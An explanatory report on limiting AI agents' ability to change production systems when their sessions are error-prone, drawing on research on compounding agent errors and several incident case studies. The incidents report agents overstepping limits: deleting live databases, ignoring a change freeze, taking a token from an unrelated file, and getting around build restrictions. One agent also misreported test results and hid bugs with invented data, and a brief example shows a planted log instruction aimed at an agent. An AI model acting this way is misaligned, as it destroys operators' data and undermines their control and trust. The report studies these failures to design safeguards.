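# Restricting AI agents from changing live infrastructure when their sessions are error-prone

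## How AI agents come to change live systems

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. Some tools, such as web search, only fetch information. Others give the agent a command line, which it can use to restart a server, open a firewall or delete a database. Companies now use agents for this kind of work on live ("production") systems, which real users or operations currently depend on. They therefore have to decide what an agent may change without a person's consent, and several reported data losses have made that decision more urgent.

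The model produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and applies limits. A session is one continuous run of an agent. At each step, the harness gives the model the session's history so far, including its messages, actions, results and any mistakes. Write access is the technical ability to change a system, as opposed to reading it or proposing a change for someone else to make.

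### Where the changes land

Most software teams keep at least two copies of a system, a production copy that customers use and a staging copy where engineers test changes first. Microsoft's *Run modes*, a guide to the company's Azure SRE Agent for repairing cloud services, gives an example of how the agent treats each one. When a staging app runs slowly, the agent restarts it and reports afterwards. For a slow production app, it proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and waits for someone to approve.

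An agent's credentials determine whether it can reach production. A credential is a password, key or token that a program uses to prove its identity, and its scope is the set of actions it allows and resources it gives access to. A reporting tool whose credential only lets it read the sales table cannot delete that table, however badly the tool malfunctions. AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) advises customers to keep the scope small. For example, if a company's application doesn't use Amazon's RDS database service, the agent's permissions should exclude it.

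Engineers now define much of their infrastructure in code that describes the servers and networks they want, and a tool such as Terraform or Pulumi creates or alters the real ones to match. *When AI Agents Meet Production Infrastructure*, a talk by Bell, an engineer at Pulumi, gives an everyday example in which someone prompts an agent for a job that runs at 6 a.m., and a few lines of Python set up the schedule in AWS. This is convenient, but it also means that an agent built to write code can change a network by running one command.

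The harm a wrong change can do depends on how many systems, records and users it can affect, which engineers call its blast radius. A bad edit to a test server spoils a test, but a bad edit to a company's DNS record, which tells browsers where to find its website, can cut off every visitor. The blast radius is often hard to see from where the agent is working. Bell's examples include deleting a storage bucket that somebody else depends on.

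Rollback means returning a system to its state before a change. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment service whose new release fills up its memory until checkouts stall. Restarting the service may help for a while, but going back to the previous release removes the cause. Reinstalling an old release doesn't restore deleted data, which requires a backup, a separate copy of the data. If someone deletes the orders table at noon, last night's backup restores everything except that morning's orders.

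Some protections are staff customs. During a change freeze, a company forbids all but essential changes, as a retailer might in the week of its biggest sale. An engineer is also usually on call to answer alarms, even at night. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, outline how an agent would respond when a service slows down after a routine release. The agent would look up recent changes, run a few useful queries on logs and measurements, and propose a remedy such as switching off the new feature. Any change would then go through checks and a small trial before it reached everyone.

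### One request, from instruction to effect

In March 2026, AWS (2026) announced the general release of its DevOps Agent, which investigates outages and handles routine operations work. At first, the agent could read a customer's systems but not change them. From 25 August, according to AWS's *What's new*, customers could also let it create and modify resources. Three days later, Takayama (2026) published *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, which describes a test of the feature on a demonstration system with a network fault.

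The agent investigated and wrote a plan whose main step was CreateRoute, an operation that adds a path for network traffic. Takayama then told the agent, in a chat window, to carry out the plan. The model responded with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and the operation to perform with it. The harness held the call, leaving the network unchanged, until Takayama pressed an Approve button. AWS then issued a temporary credential for that one operation. The call went to AWS with this credential, AWS added the route, and the application recovered.

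A limit can sit at any point along this path.

| Point | What happens there | Limits that can sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It produces a tool call as text | A written instruction in its input |
| Harness | It runs the call or holds it | A missing tool, a list of forbidden operations, an approval gate |
| Credential | It travels with the call as proof of identity | A scope that covers only some actions and resources |
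| Cloud provider or database | It checks the credential and carries out the operation | Access rules, a setting that blocks deletion |

(An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until a person or an independent check allows it.)

The layers matter because any one of them may be too permissive. The standing role that AWS supplies for its agent blocks services that manage identities and credentials, except for a few lookups, and permits nearly everything else on every resource. AWS treats this role as an upper limit. The temporary credential carries a second, much narrower policy, and an operation goes through only if both allow it. The narrower policy blocked Takayama's first attempt, which involved a different fault. The plan was to restore a firewall rule in front of a database. The role permitted this, but the request failed because AWS had not put the operation on the list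 from which it builds the temporary policies. Deletions are restricted further. The agent refuses to delete a database table or a server even when the role permits it and the operator has approved, because AWS believes people should do this themselves, with their own credentials.

Microsoft also separates approval from access, and its agent needs both before it can act. If the agent's own identity has read-only access, it can ask an administrator to authorise a single operation. Microsoft says the agent then returns to its own identity and keeps none of the administrator's permissions.

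Companies can also put their own checkpoint between the harness and the provider. Zhao and colleagues recommend a broker, a program that inspects each call's parameters, removes secrets and applies policy before anything runs. In their design, access is read-only by default, and every write has to pass through one gate.

### Coding agents and operations agents

Companies deploy the AWS and Microsoft operations agents to diagnose and repair faults in running services, which includes changing those services. In one of two incidents that Microsoft describes, a web application failed its health check because a setting had cut off public access to its database. The agent found the setting, restored public access and added a firewall rule. In the other incident, it found and stopped runaway processes that were overloading a machine. In both cases, people only approved the agent's actions. Microsoft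 says elsewhere that the agent can run anything a person could run from Azure's command line.

A coding agent's job is to write and test software, but it can end up changing live infrastructure when it runs a deployment command or alters a database to make the new code work. Bell argues that these agents don't distinguish harmless commands from ruinous ones, because each is just another tool call. In his example, an agent was asked to remove one file from a code repository's history. It reported success, but the file was still there and several days of work were permanently lost.

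In 2026, operations agents usually ask for approval by default before they act. AWS leaves its agent's write actions off until a customer enables them, and then requires approval for each one. By December AWS had renamed the agent AWS Ops Agent, and the 2 December entry in AWS's *Document history* describes repair plans that run one stage at a time and can be stopped or rolled back. *Mitigation Actions*, Resolve AI's documentation for a competing product, describes a stricter design in which the agent only proposes actions and never has direct access to the functions that would write to a customer's monitoring systems.

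Microsoft goes furthest in letting an agent act alone. Its incident plans require approval at first, but a customer can switch a particular kind of incident to autonomous operation. Microsoft suggests doing this after two to four weeks of watching which proposals people always accept, though it still recommends requiring approval for production incidents.

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 research systems built on language models and found that only two can make changes by themselves, within narrow limits. Neither has yet been through a controlled trial that measured recovery and side effects in production. Of the other 20, 14 only give advice and six are read-only. Bilal and colleagues similarly conclude that the evidence is fairly strong for agents that read and diagnose, but weaker for agents that come closer to making changes.

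Whether a coding agent can change a live system depends largely on the developer's settings and the credentials within its reach. A developer who has logged in to the production account and then starts an agent in the same terminal may have given it write access without deciding to. Terraform normally prints the planned changes and waits for a "yes", but its auto-approve option skips the wait. Deployment is also getting easier. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* (2026), AWS now offers a service that lets developers use coding agents to go from code to a live application. The demonstration began in a local environment that needed no AWS account, and the deployment settings included a gradual rollout and a rollback option. These precautions are sensible, but they help only with changes made through the service.

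### Why an instruction is not a permission

The easiest limit to set is an instruction in the model's input, such as "Do not touch production." Models follow such instructions much of the time. But the instruction sits among the task, the error messages and perhaps thousands of lines of logs, and it works only if the model gives it enough weight at every step. The model also has to know what counts as production. An agent can follow the instruction as it understands it and still delete a live server, because the server is named "app-2" and nothing the agent has seen marks it as live.

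A separate program enforces permissions by checking each call and rejecting it if the credential lacks the right, whatever reasoning led to the call. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* (2026) reports a comparison by Bice of AWS with chess, where the rules determine how a piece moves and no one has to ask the piece to comply.

The location of the check matters as much as its wording, because an agent that can edit files may be able to edit the file that holds its own restrictions. MarketBeat reports that at the same AWS conference, Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at the company, described an experiment in which an agent working on a software build tried to get around restrictions to obtain a package.

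Greenlight, an AWS service that was still in preview in December 2026, checks an agent's tool calls from outside the agent's reach. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) explains that it runs outside the harness and blocks calls that break rules the customer has approved. It also denies access to tools and network destinations unless someone has allowed them. Developers can ask Greenlight to suggest rules through a plugin for Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. An AWS gateway or Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, then enforces the rules. Greenlight uses formal logic to look for any sequence of calls that would break a rule. Finding none amounts to a proof, but Computertrends notes that the proof covers only the rules and the system that the customer has modelled. If the customer chose the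 wrong rules, Greenlight will still enforce them.

Even a well-chosen permission does not account for how a session has gone. An agent allowed to change network routes can use the same credential in the fifth minute, with a clear diagnosis, or in the ninetieth, after three failed repairs and a misread log. A person at an approval gate could tell the two situations apart only by seeing the session's history, and the sample request in Microsoft's guide contains only a finding, a proposed action and a warning about downtime.

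Current systems mostly grant permission by identity and by task. AWS's new identity service for agents, described in ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026), gives every agent and sub-agent verifiable credentials, and Microsoft lets customers set how much autonomy an agent has for each kind of incident. Both are normally set before the session starts. Delta Air Lines, however, has built a switch that blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). The switch cuts the agent off completely, whereas a gentler measure might remove only its write access and still let it read and propose changes. Should an agent's permission to change a live system also depend on how its session is going?

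## What makes an agent's session error-prone

Restricting an agent's permissions when its session is error-prone requires an exact definition of "error-prone". A session is error-prone, or degraded, when the agent's next action is more likely to be wrong than it would be if the same agent were doing the same task with a clean history.

Take an agent that has spent an hour on a slow database. An engineer could open a new session with the same model, tools and permissions, and give it a short, accurate note of the instructions, the findings so far and the database's present condition. If the new session would be less likely to get the next action wrong, the old one is error-prone. As a formula:

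P(next action wrong, given the actual history) > P(next action wrong, given the accurate note)

An agent is more likely to make mistakes in an error-prone session, but it may still produce a perfect repair. The increase in risk can be small or large, so a company that bases a rule on it has to choose how large an increase matters. During an outage, nobody can see both the raised probability of error and the normal one. The evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's history and from comparisons across many recorded runs.

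*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a wrong step strictly. A step is wrong if the agent commits to a decision that changes something, the decision was wrong given the evidence available at the time, and it leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Reading a log is therefore not an error, nor is a sensible restart that happens not to help. For live systems, it makes sense to also count any action that breaks an instruction, such as editing a database the user had said not to touch.

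### Other reasons an agent fails

A weak model makes many mistakes even when its session history is clean. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 21 combinations of model and harness on the same command-line tasks, and the combinations completed between 19% and 45% of them. A company using a combination near the bottom of that range needs a better agent, because its current one would do about as badly in a fresh session.

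Hard tasks also make a session more likely to fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two repair jobs from the web framework Django. One agent attempted each job ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Because the agent usually fails the harder job, a failed run on it doesn't indicate a problem specific to that session.

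Hostile input is a separate problem because an attacker can pick the moment and the target, which makes error rates from ordinary work a poor guide to the risk. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) separates threats that arise from flaws within the agent from threats that an outside adversary starts. An attacker might plant a line in a log file telling the agent to open a firewall. The two problems can overlap, because the planted text stays in the session's history if the session continues after the attack.

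Sometimes the model provider's service causes the errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of them, the provider's content filter had rejected a request and crashed the directing agent. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written, so anyone judging the session by its last line would have blamed a model for the failure.

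### How a history produces errors

A session can go wrong when an agent keeps working from a false premise, an unchecked assumption about the task or the machine. Zhao, Li and colleagues annotated 1,794 runs of command-line agents that used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, they marked the error that decided the outcome. False premises were the most common cause, accounting for 30.7% of the failed runs.

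One agent had to create a shared folder, and it began its command with "sudo", a program that runs other commands with administrator rights. The command failed with an error saying that sudo could not be found. The program wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It then created the folder in the wrong place and carefully set up the access rules there.

Such errors last because each later command makes sense if the mistaken premise is true. The mistaken conclusion stays in the history, alongside facts that the agent did check. Contrary evidence often turns up but has no effect. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that in 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. These percentages are provisional because Claude, an AI model, labelled the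 runs and the researchers have not yet had people check a sample.

**Imitation of past errors.** A language model learns to produce likely continuations of its input, and a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes may be another mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn gave the model a word, and it had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The researchers scored the change in the total, so a correct addition to a wrong total still counted as correct.

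Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which could have been due to the length of the history or the errors in it. To find out, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with their own and controlled what share were wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, so length mattered. It fell further as the share of errors rose. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history but still got worse with more errors.

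Qwen3 models with "thinking" enabled, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for success rather than a likely continuation, or that removing the reasoning of earlier turns from the history may have helped. For models without thinking, instructions to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem, but deleting earlier turns reduced it.

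Most capable agents now reason before acting, so imitating earlier mistakes may be a smaller danger for them than the main result suggests. But the running-sum task makes it unusually easy to recover from mistakes, because the dictionary and all the requested words stay in view and a model can work out the answer without relying on its earlier totals. An agent repairing a server can't disregard its earlier mistakes in this way, because they have changed the server.

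**Long histories.** A long history can make an agent more error-prone even when every line is accurate. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites work by Gamage in which models broke prohibitions more often as a conversation went on, apparently because the prohibition made up less and less of the input. The newest evidence on ordinary task success is more reassuring. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), models that can take in a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) scored about the same when their history was replaced with a summary once it reached a set size, between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. This suggests that long histories weren't doing serious damage on those tasks, since cutting them should otherwise have raised scores.

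**Instructions can be lost in a summary.** A model can read only so much at once, so harnesses periodically compress the history, which is called compaction. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), Claude Code and Codex both have a model write a summary as the limit approaches. In one such procedure, described in *RECAP* (2026), the harness pauses the task and prompts the model for a handoff note that covers progress, decisions, constraints and next steps. It then keeps only the original task, the note, and the most recent action with its result.

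Under that procedure, a rule in the original request survives word for word, but one the user adds an hour later survives only if the summary includes it, and often it doesn't. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often work out what it was building from the files on disk, but a rule like "don't touch the billing database" may exist only in the conversation. On one benchmark, more rules disappeared as summaries accumulated.

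*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complied at first. Then a summary left out this instruction and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

Compaction removes any instruction that the summary leaves out, whereas in the gradual weakening that Gamage reports, the instruction remains in the long history and the model may still act on it. Summaries can also introduce falsehoods. Wang and colleagues give the example of a note that turns "not checked" into "verified", after which the agent would have no reason to check.

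After its session history has been summarized, an agent may finish its task just as often but break rules more often. A benchmark score would mostly miss this, since it usually measures whether the agent built the right thing.

**Repeated failing actions.** Agents often continue long after a run has become hopeless. Zhao, Li and colleagues studied what agents did in failed runs after the last point at which they might have recovered. Only 18% of the agents stopped quickly, while 15% kept trying essentially the same approach, typically for 17 more steps, and 24% repeatedly tried to fix the wrong thing, typically for 21 steps.

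Changing the plan helps little if the diagnosis is still wrong. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 of 95 cases, usually by retrying or planning again. None of these responses fully removed the underlying error. Typically, the agent chose a different next action but kept the false premise, and the loop came back in another form. This mostly wastes time in a test environment, but on a live system each failed repair may also alter the evidence that the next diagnosis relies on.

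### What one wrong step says about the next

In the simplest model of a long task, earlier steps have no effect on later ones. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting t steps right in a row is p^t. At 99% per step, the chance of 100 correct steps is about 37%, and the chance of a perfect run falls below one half at step 69. At 99.9% per step, it falls below one half at step 693. In general, the chance of a perfect run drops to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

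Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes the chance of success is the same at every step, whatever came before, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Real agents do correct mistakes, and their chance of another error changes considerably after a wrong step.

The largest body of evidence on this comes from Rahman and colleagues, who analysed 2,518 agent runs to build a benchmark called TRAVERSE. The runs covered 1,851 command-line tasks, which the researchers call computer use, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. The agents used models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. Software repair runs averaged 28 steps and computer-use runs 33, and some runs reached 200. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The software repair and computer-use runs also have a label for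 every step, marking it correct or wrong.

Rahman and colleagues then counted how often wrong steps followed correct ones and how often they followed other wrong ones. The first two rows below are their measurements, and the rest come from a simple calculation.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong, after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong, after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
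| Share of steps wrong in the long run | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Average length of a burst of wrong steps | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Average stretch of correct steps between bursts | 33 steps | 19 steps |

The calculation assumes that each step is either correct or wrong, and that the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. In software engineering, a correct step is followed by a wrong one 3.0% of the time. A wrong step is followed by another wrong one 40.4% of the time and by a correct one the other 59.6%. Over a long run, moves into error must balance moves out of it. If w is the share of wrong steps, then w × 0.596 = (1 − w) × 0.030, which gives w = 0.030/0.626, or 4.8%. A burst of consecutive wrong steps has a 59.6% chance of ending after each step, so it lasts 1/0.596, or about 1.7, steps on average.

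Bursts concentrate the errors in fewer sessions. If 4.8% of steps were wrong independently of one another, about 25% of 28-step sessions would contain no error, compared with about 42% in the chain.

The chain's short memory is what matters to a company setting permissions. Ten mistakes followed by one correct step leave the risk at 3.0%, the same as in a session without errors. The risk also falls quickly after an error even if nobody checks the steps in between. In software engineering it is 40% after one step, 18% after two, 10% after three and about 5.5% after five. In computer use it is still about 15% after five steps, against a long-run level of 11.2%. The measured rates alone therefore justify pausing an agent's changes for a few steps after an error. Limiting them for the rest of the session would require evidence that the damage outlasts the next correct step.

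The chain may well understate how long trouble lasts, because a step can be labelled correct while an earlier mistake remains uncorrected. If an agent misdiagnoses a fault and then reads a log file, reading the file counts as a correct step even though the diagnosis is still wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step labelled correct.

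The researchers measured recovery over the whole run, counting an agent as recovered if it eventually solved the task. In runs that contained a mistake, agents recovered 30.5% of the time and never acknowledged the first mistake 38.5% of the time. Software agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed the error. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%. The researchers describe these recovery results as directional because they come from smaller samples.

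Zhao, Li and colleagues report that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. This is much higher than the 30.5% in TRAVERSE, mainly because it is a share of successful runs rather than of all runs with an error. About 433 of their 610 successes and all 1,184 failures included an error, so about 27% of the runs with an error ended in success, which is close to the TRAVERSE figure. Both collections draw heavily on the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

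### Hard tasks as an alternative explanation

The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a wrong step may just be a sign that the task is probably hard. Suppose that a tenth of all steps come from hard tasks, where 40% of steps are wrong, and the rest come from easy tasks, where 1% are. Even if no step affects any other within a task, the error rate across all the steps would be about 3.5% after a correct step and 33% after a wrong one. These hypothetical rates are close to the real ones, even though no session in the example deteriorates.

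Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show that a predictor of agent failure can score well without using any information from the run itself. Studies often score predictors by how reliably they rank failed runs as riskier than successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the collections of runs the team examined, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind that score were between different combinations of model and task. A predictor that knew only how often each combination failed scored as high as 0.945. Among repeated attempts at the same task by the same model, it scored 0.5 because it rated every attempt as equally risky. Monitors that did read the run scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early on, though the signal grew stronger later.

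A study has to hold the task fixed to rule out difficulty as the explanation. The running-sum test does this by injecting errors, and it shows a causal effect, but only for models that answer without thinking first. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared runs of the same model on the same realistic tool tasks. It identified the tool calls that successful runs of each task had in common, then measured how closely other runs kept to that set. One call outside the set raised the chance that the next would also be outside it by 22.7 percentage points, more than double the usual rate. An unusual call isn't necessarily wrong, but failed runs strayed further from the set than successful ones.

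The gap between successful and failed runs was absent in the first half of the runs and grew afterwards. This fits the near-chance scores of the early monitors and makes it less likely that the failed runs had started on a worse path. Lee also reports that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by the midpoint raised their success rate by 8.8 points. This nearly fits the definition of an error-prone session, since the same model did better on the same task without its earlier history.

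Task difficulty probably accounts for part of the jump in TRAVERSE, but nobody has measured how much. A fresh session should reduce errors caused by the session's history, but it won't make a hard task easier. Limiting changes to a live system might be sensible in either case.

### How long the damage lasts

Rahman and colleagues found some evidence that mistakes have lasting effects on a run. They had AI models classify each mistake as either new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share that were consequences of earlier mistakes rose from 42% in the first third of a run to 61% in the last third.

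The share of inherited mistakes is bound to rise somewhat, because a session starts with no mistakes to inherit. The two-state chain can be used to estimate roughly how much. If "inherited" means "directly after another wrong step", a session that starts clean reaches its steady share within several steps, and the share is only five or six points higher in the last third than in the first. The observed rise was 19 points, which suggests that mistakes have effects well beyond the next step. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two AI judges agreed only moderately well on which mistakes were fresh, and many of the late errors may come from long runs on hard tasks.

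A case from Zhao, Li and colleagues shows the kind of damage that the chain misses. An agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent carried on as though it had worked. It wrote every page in the wrong folder and saw no error until step 23, when the version-control program reported that it was not in a repository. The pages themselves may have been fine, but the agent was wrong about which folder it was in, and a run of apparently successful commands did not correct that mistake.

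Wang and colleagues model a session as clean, contaminated, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean session becomes contaminated with probability q, which means it now contains an error that later steps may use. A contaminated session recovers with probability r, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. Contamination applies to the whole session, so individual steps can still look correct, but one such step does not make the session clean again.

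Wang and colleagues chose values to illustrate their model rather than fitting them to data. At each step, a clean session has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated (q), and a contaminated session has a 5% chance of failing (b). If contaminated sessions never recover, about 10% of sessions avoid failure for 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step (r), about 60% do. A contaminated spell lasts 1/(r + b) steps on average. That is 20 steps without recovery, always ending in failure, and 3.3 steps with it. The case for a session-long limit therefore depends heavily on r.

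In the 88 question-answering runs that Wang and colleagues labelled, the original fault typically entered 18% of the way through and took another 67% of the run to show up as a failure. But they selected only failed runs, in which contamination is most likely to have lasted. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that successful recoveries typically took five steps, while failed attempts typically took 12.

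Some errors, but not all, cause lasting contamination. A fixed pause of a few steps would be too short for the agent in the wrong folder, which produced no visible error for more than 15 steps. Restricting the whole session would be excessive for an agent that mistyped a command, saw the error message and fixed it. These cases differ in whether anything has tested the faulty premise since the error, which can't be determined by counting steps.

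Almost all of this evidence comes from test environments. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no action touched a shared or outside system. A live service might have a higher r, because alarms and health checks expose some mistakes quickly. It might also have a higher b, because an agent that has deleted the only copy of a table cannot restore the table by correcting its diagnosis.

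## Whether destructive actions come from error-prone sessions

Between July 2025 and July 2026, at least four people publicly reported that an AI agent had deleted their live database, and the Financial Times linked another agent to a disruption at AWS. If those agents were in error-prone sessions, restricting changes to live infrastructure during such sessions might have prevented the losses.

Identifying an error-prone session requires comparing it with a fresh session on the same task, and nobody has published such a comparison for these incidents. The next best evidence is what went wrong before the destructive command. In two of the five cases, the session had been visibly in trouble for some time. In another, the agent met a single obstacle and improvised. In the remaining two, no earlier trouble is known and the agent simply had too much access.

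### Trouble before the loss

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. On the night of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* in his newsletter, alexeyondata. Claude Code advised him to keep that site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he put both into one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

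Terraform keeps a state file that lists the servers and databases it manages. Grigorev had left his on an old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but it had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to find and delete them. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one.

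The agent then reported that it could not finish the clean-up with AWS's command-line tool and would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file. It reasoned that Terraform had created the duplicates and so could remove them cleanly. This would have made sense with the state file from earlier that evening, but the old file listed the course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, network, servers and automatic backups.

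Fortune (2026) attributes the loss, which included years of course data, to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake started the trouble, but alone it produced only duplicates. The deletion also required switching state files, which happened after the session had already gone wrong. AWS found a copy of the database that was not visible to Grigorev in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

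This case fits the definition of an error-prone session well. A new session given an accurate note, including that the state file now described the course platform, would probably not have run the command. The agent also had this evidence in its session history, since it had unpacked the folder itself, but it kept acting on its earlier assumption.

Asking Grigorev for approval might not have saved the database, though. He saw the agent's explanation, thought it logical and let the command run. He was not a novice, as he told Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches Terraform. He would have had a better chance of saving the database if he had reviewed Terraform's usual list of planned changes, but he had let the agent run Terraform commands without doing so.

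In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Replit also hosts the apps its customers build. Over several days he complained on X that the agent was overwriting code, covering up bugs with invented data and misreporting test results. He declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on executives and companies. It could do this because development work and the live app shared one database. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data.

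A company watching that project would have had good reason to withdraw the agent's write access before the deletion. Whether the session was error-prone in the strict sense is less clear, because the trouble lasted for days and Lemkin's posts don't show how much of it was still in the agent's history when it deleted the database. The agent may also have been too weak for the job from the start.

### One obstacle, then improvisation

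PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on a Friday afternoon. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the date as 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it found that its credentials did not match. It chose to fix this by deleting a volume (a storage disk) at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

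To do so, the agent needed a token. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send Railway a single request. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete storage. The volume turned out to hold the production database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the backups were stored on the same volume and that Railway's interface did not require confirmation.

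The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental businesses had no record of the bookings. PocketOS restored an old backup and rebuilt what it could from payment histories, calendars and emails. Crane wrote his post before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the rest. Railway did recover it, as Tom's Hardware later reported, so the early headlines about a destroyed database overstate the final loss.

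Crane argues that every Railway token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could already create tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the creation process didn't make it obvious which kind to pick and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Both can be right, because a token confined to staging could not have reached the production volume, but the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where a program can act more than what it can do there, and Crane wanted a token that could only change domains.

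Abdelwahab also points out that a customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent used the API, which deleted the volume immediately.

Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions any trouble before the credential mismatch, so a rule that required several mistakes would have taken effect too late. Withdrawing write access after one failed credential would have been early enough, but agents often run into failed credentials, usually without harm. The agent's search through unrelated files for a token was a more distinctive warning sign, but an agent determined to get past an obstacle could do the same in a session with no earlier mistakes.

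The case also shows a weakness in any limit that works by removing a session's own credentials. The token was in a file, so even if PocketOS had revoked every permission it had knowingly given Cursor, any session that could read that file and send a web request could still have used the token.

### An ordinary session with too much access

The database reported lost in July 2026 belonged to a personal web project hosted by Supabase, a company that runs databases for developers. The only account is the developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) relays in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The developer was reworking comparison pages with Claude Opus 5. He connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix data problems by itself.

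The agent used Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure in line with the code. One Prisma command compares two versions of that structure, and it may need a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds from a folder of recorded changes. The agent gave the command the address of the live database as the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild its tables from a folder that was out of date. All the tables lost their contents, and those missing from the old folder disappeared. The developer could restore most of the data from backups and other copies, but he had to rebuild parts of the site.

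The command was a routine comparison, and its only error was one address. A filter for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have let it through. Within minutes, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. By then, stopping could not save the data. The agent did stop promptly, though, whereas Abdelwahab argues that agents, unlike people, tend to keep going after a mistake.

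Antipov mentions no errors before the command that destroyed the database. This is weak evidence that there were none, since someone who has just lost a database has little reason to list earlier small mistakes. Still, from what is known, a limit triggered by errors in the session would not have taken effect. Read-only access to the live database would have prevented the loss.

### The disputed disruption at AWS

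The Financial Times reported in 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that AWS's own agents had contributed to outages. In the main case, in mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system. GeekWire relays the newspaper's claims, and The Standard carries Reuters's version. Amazon published a reply disputing several points of the account.

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
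|---|---|---|
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A brief interruption to one service in one of 39 regions |
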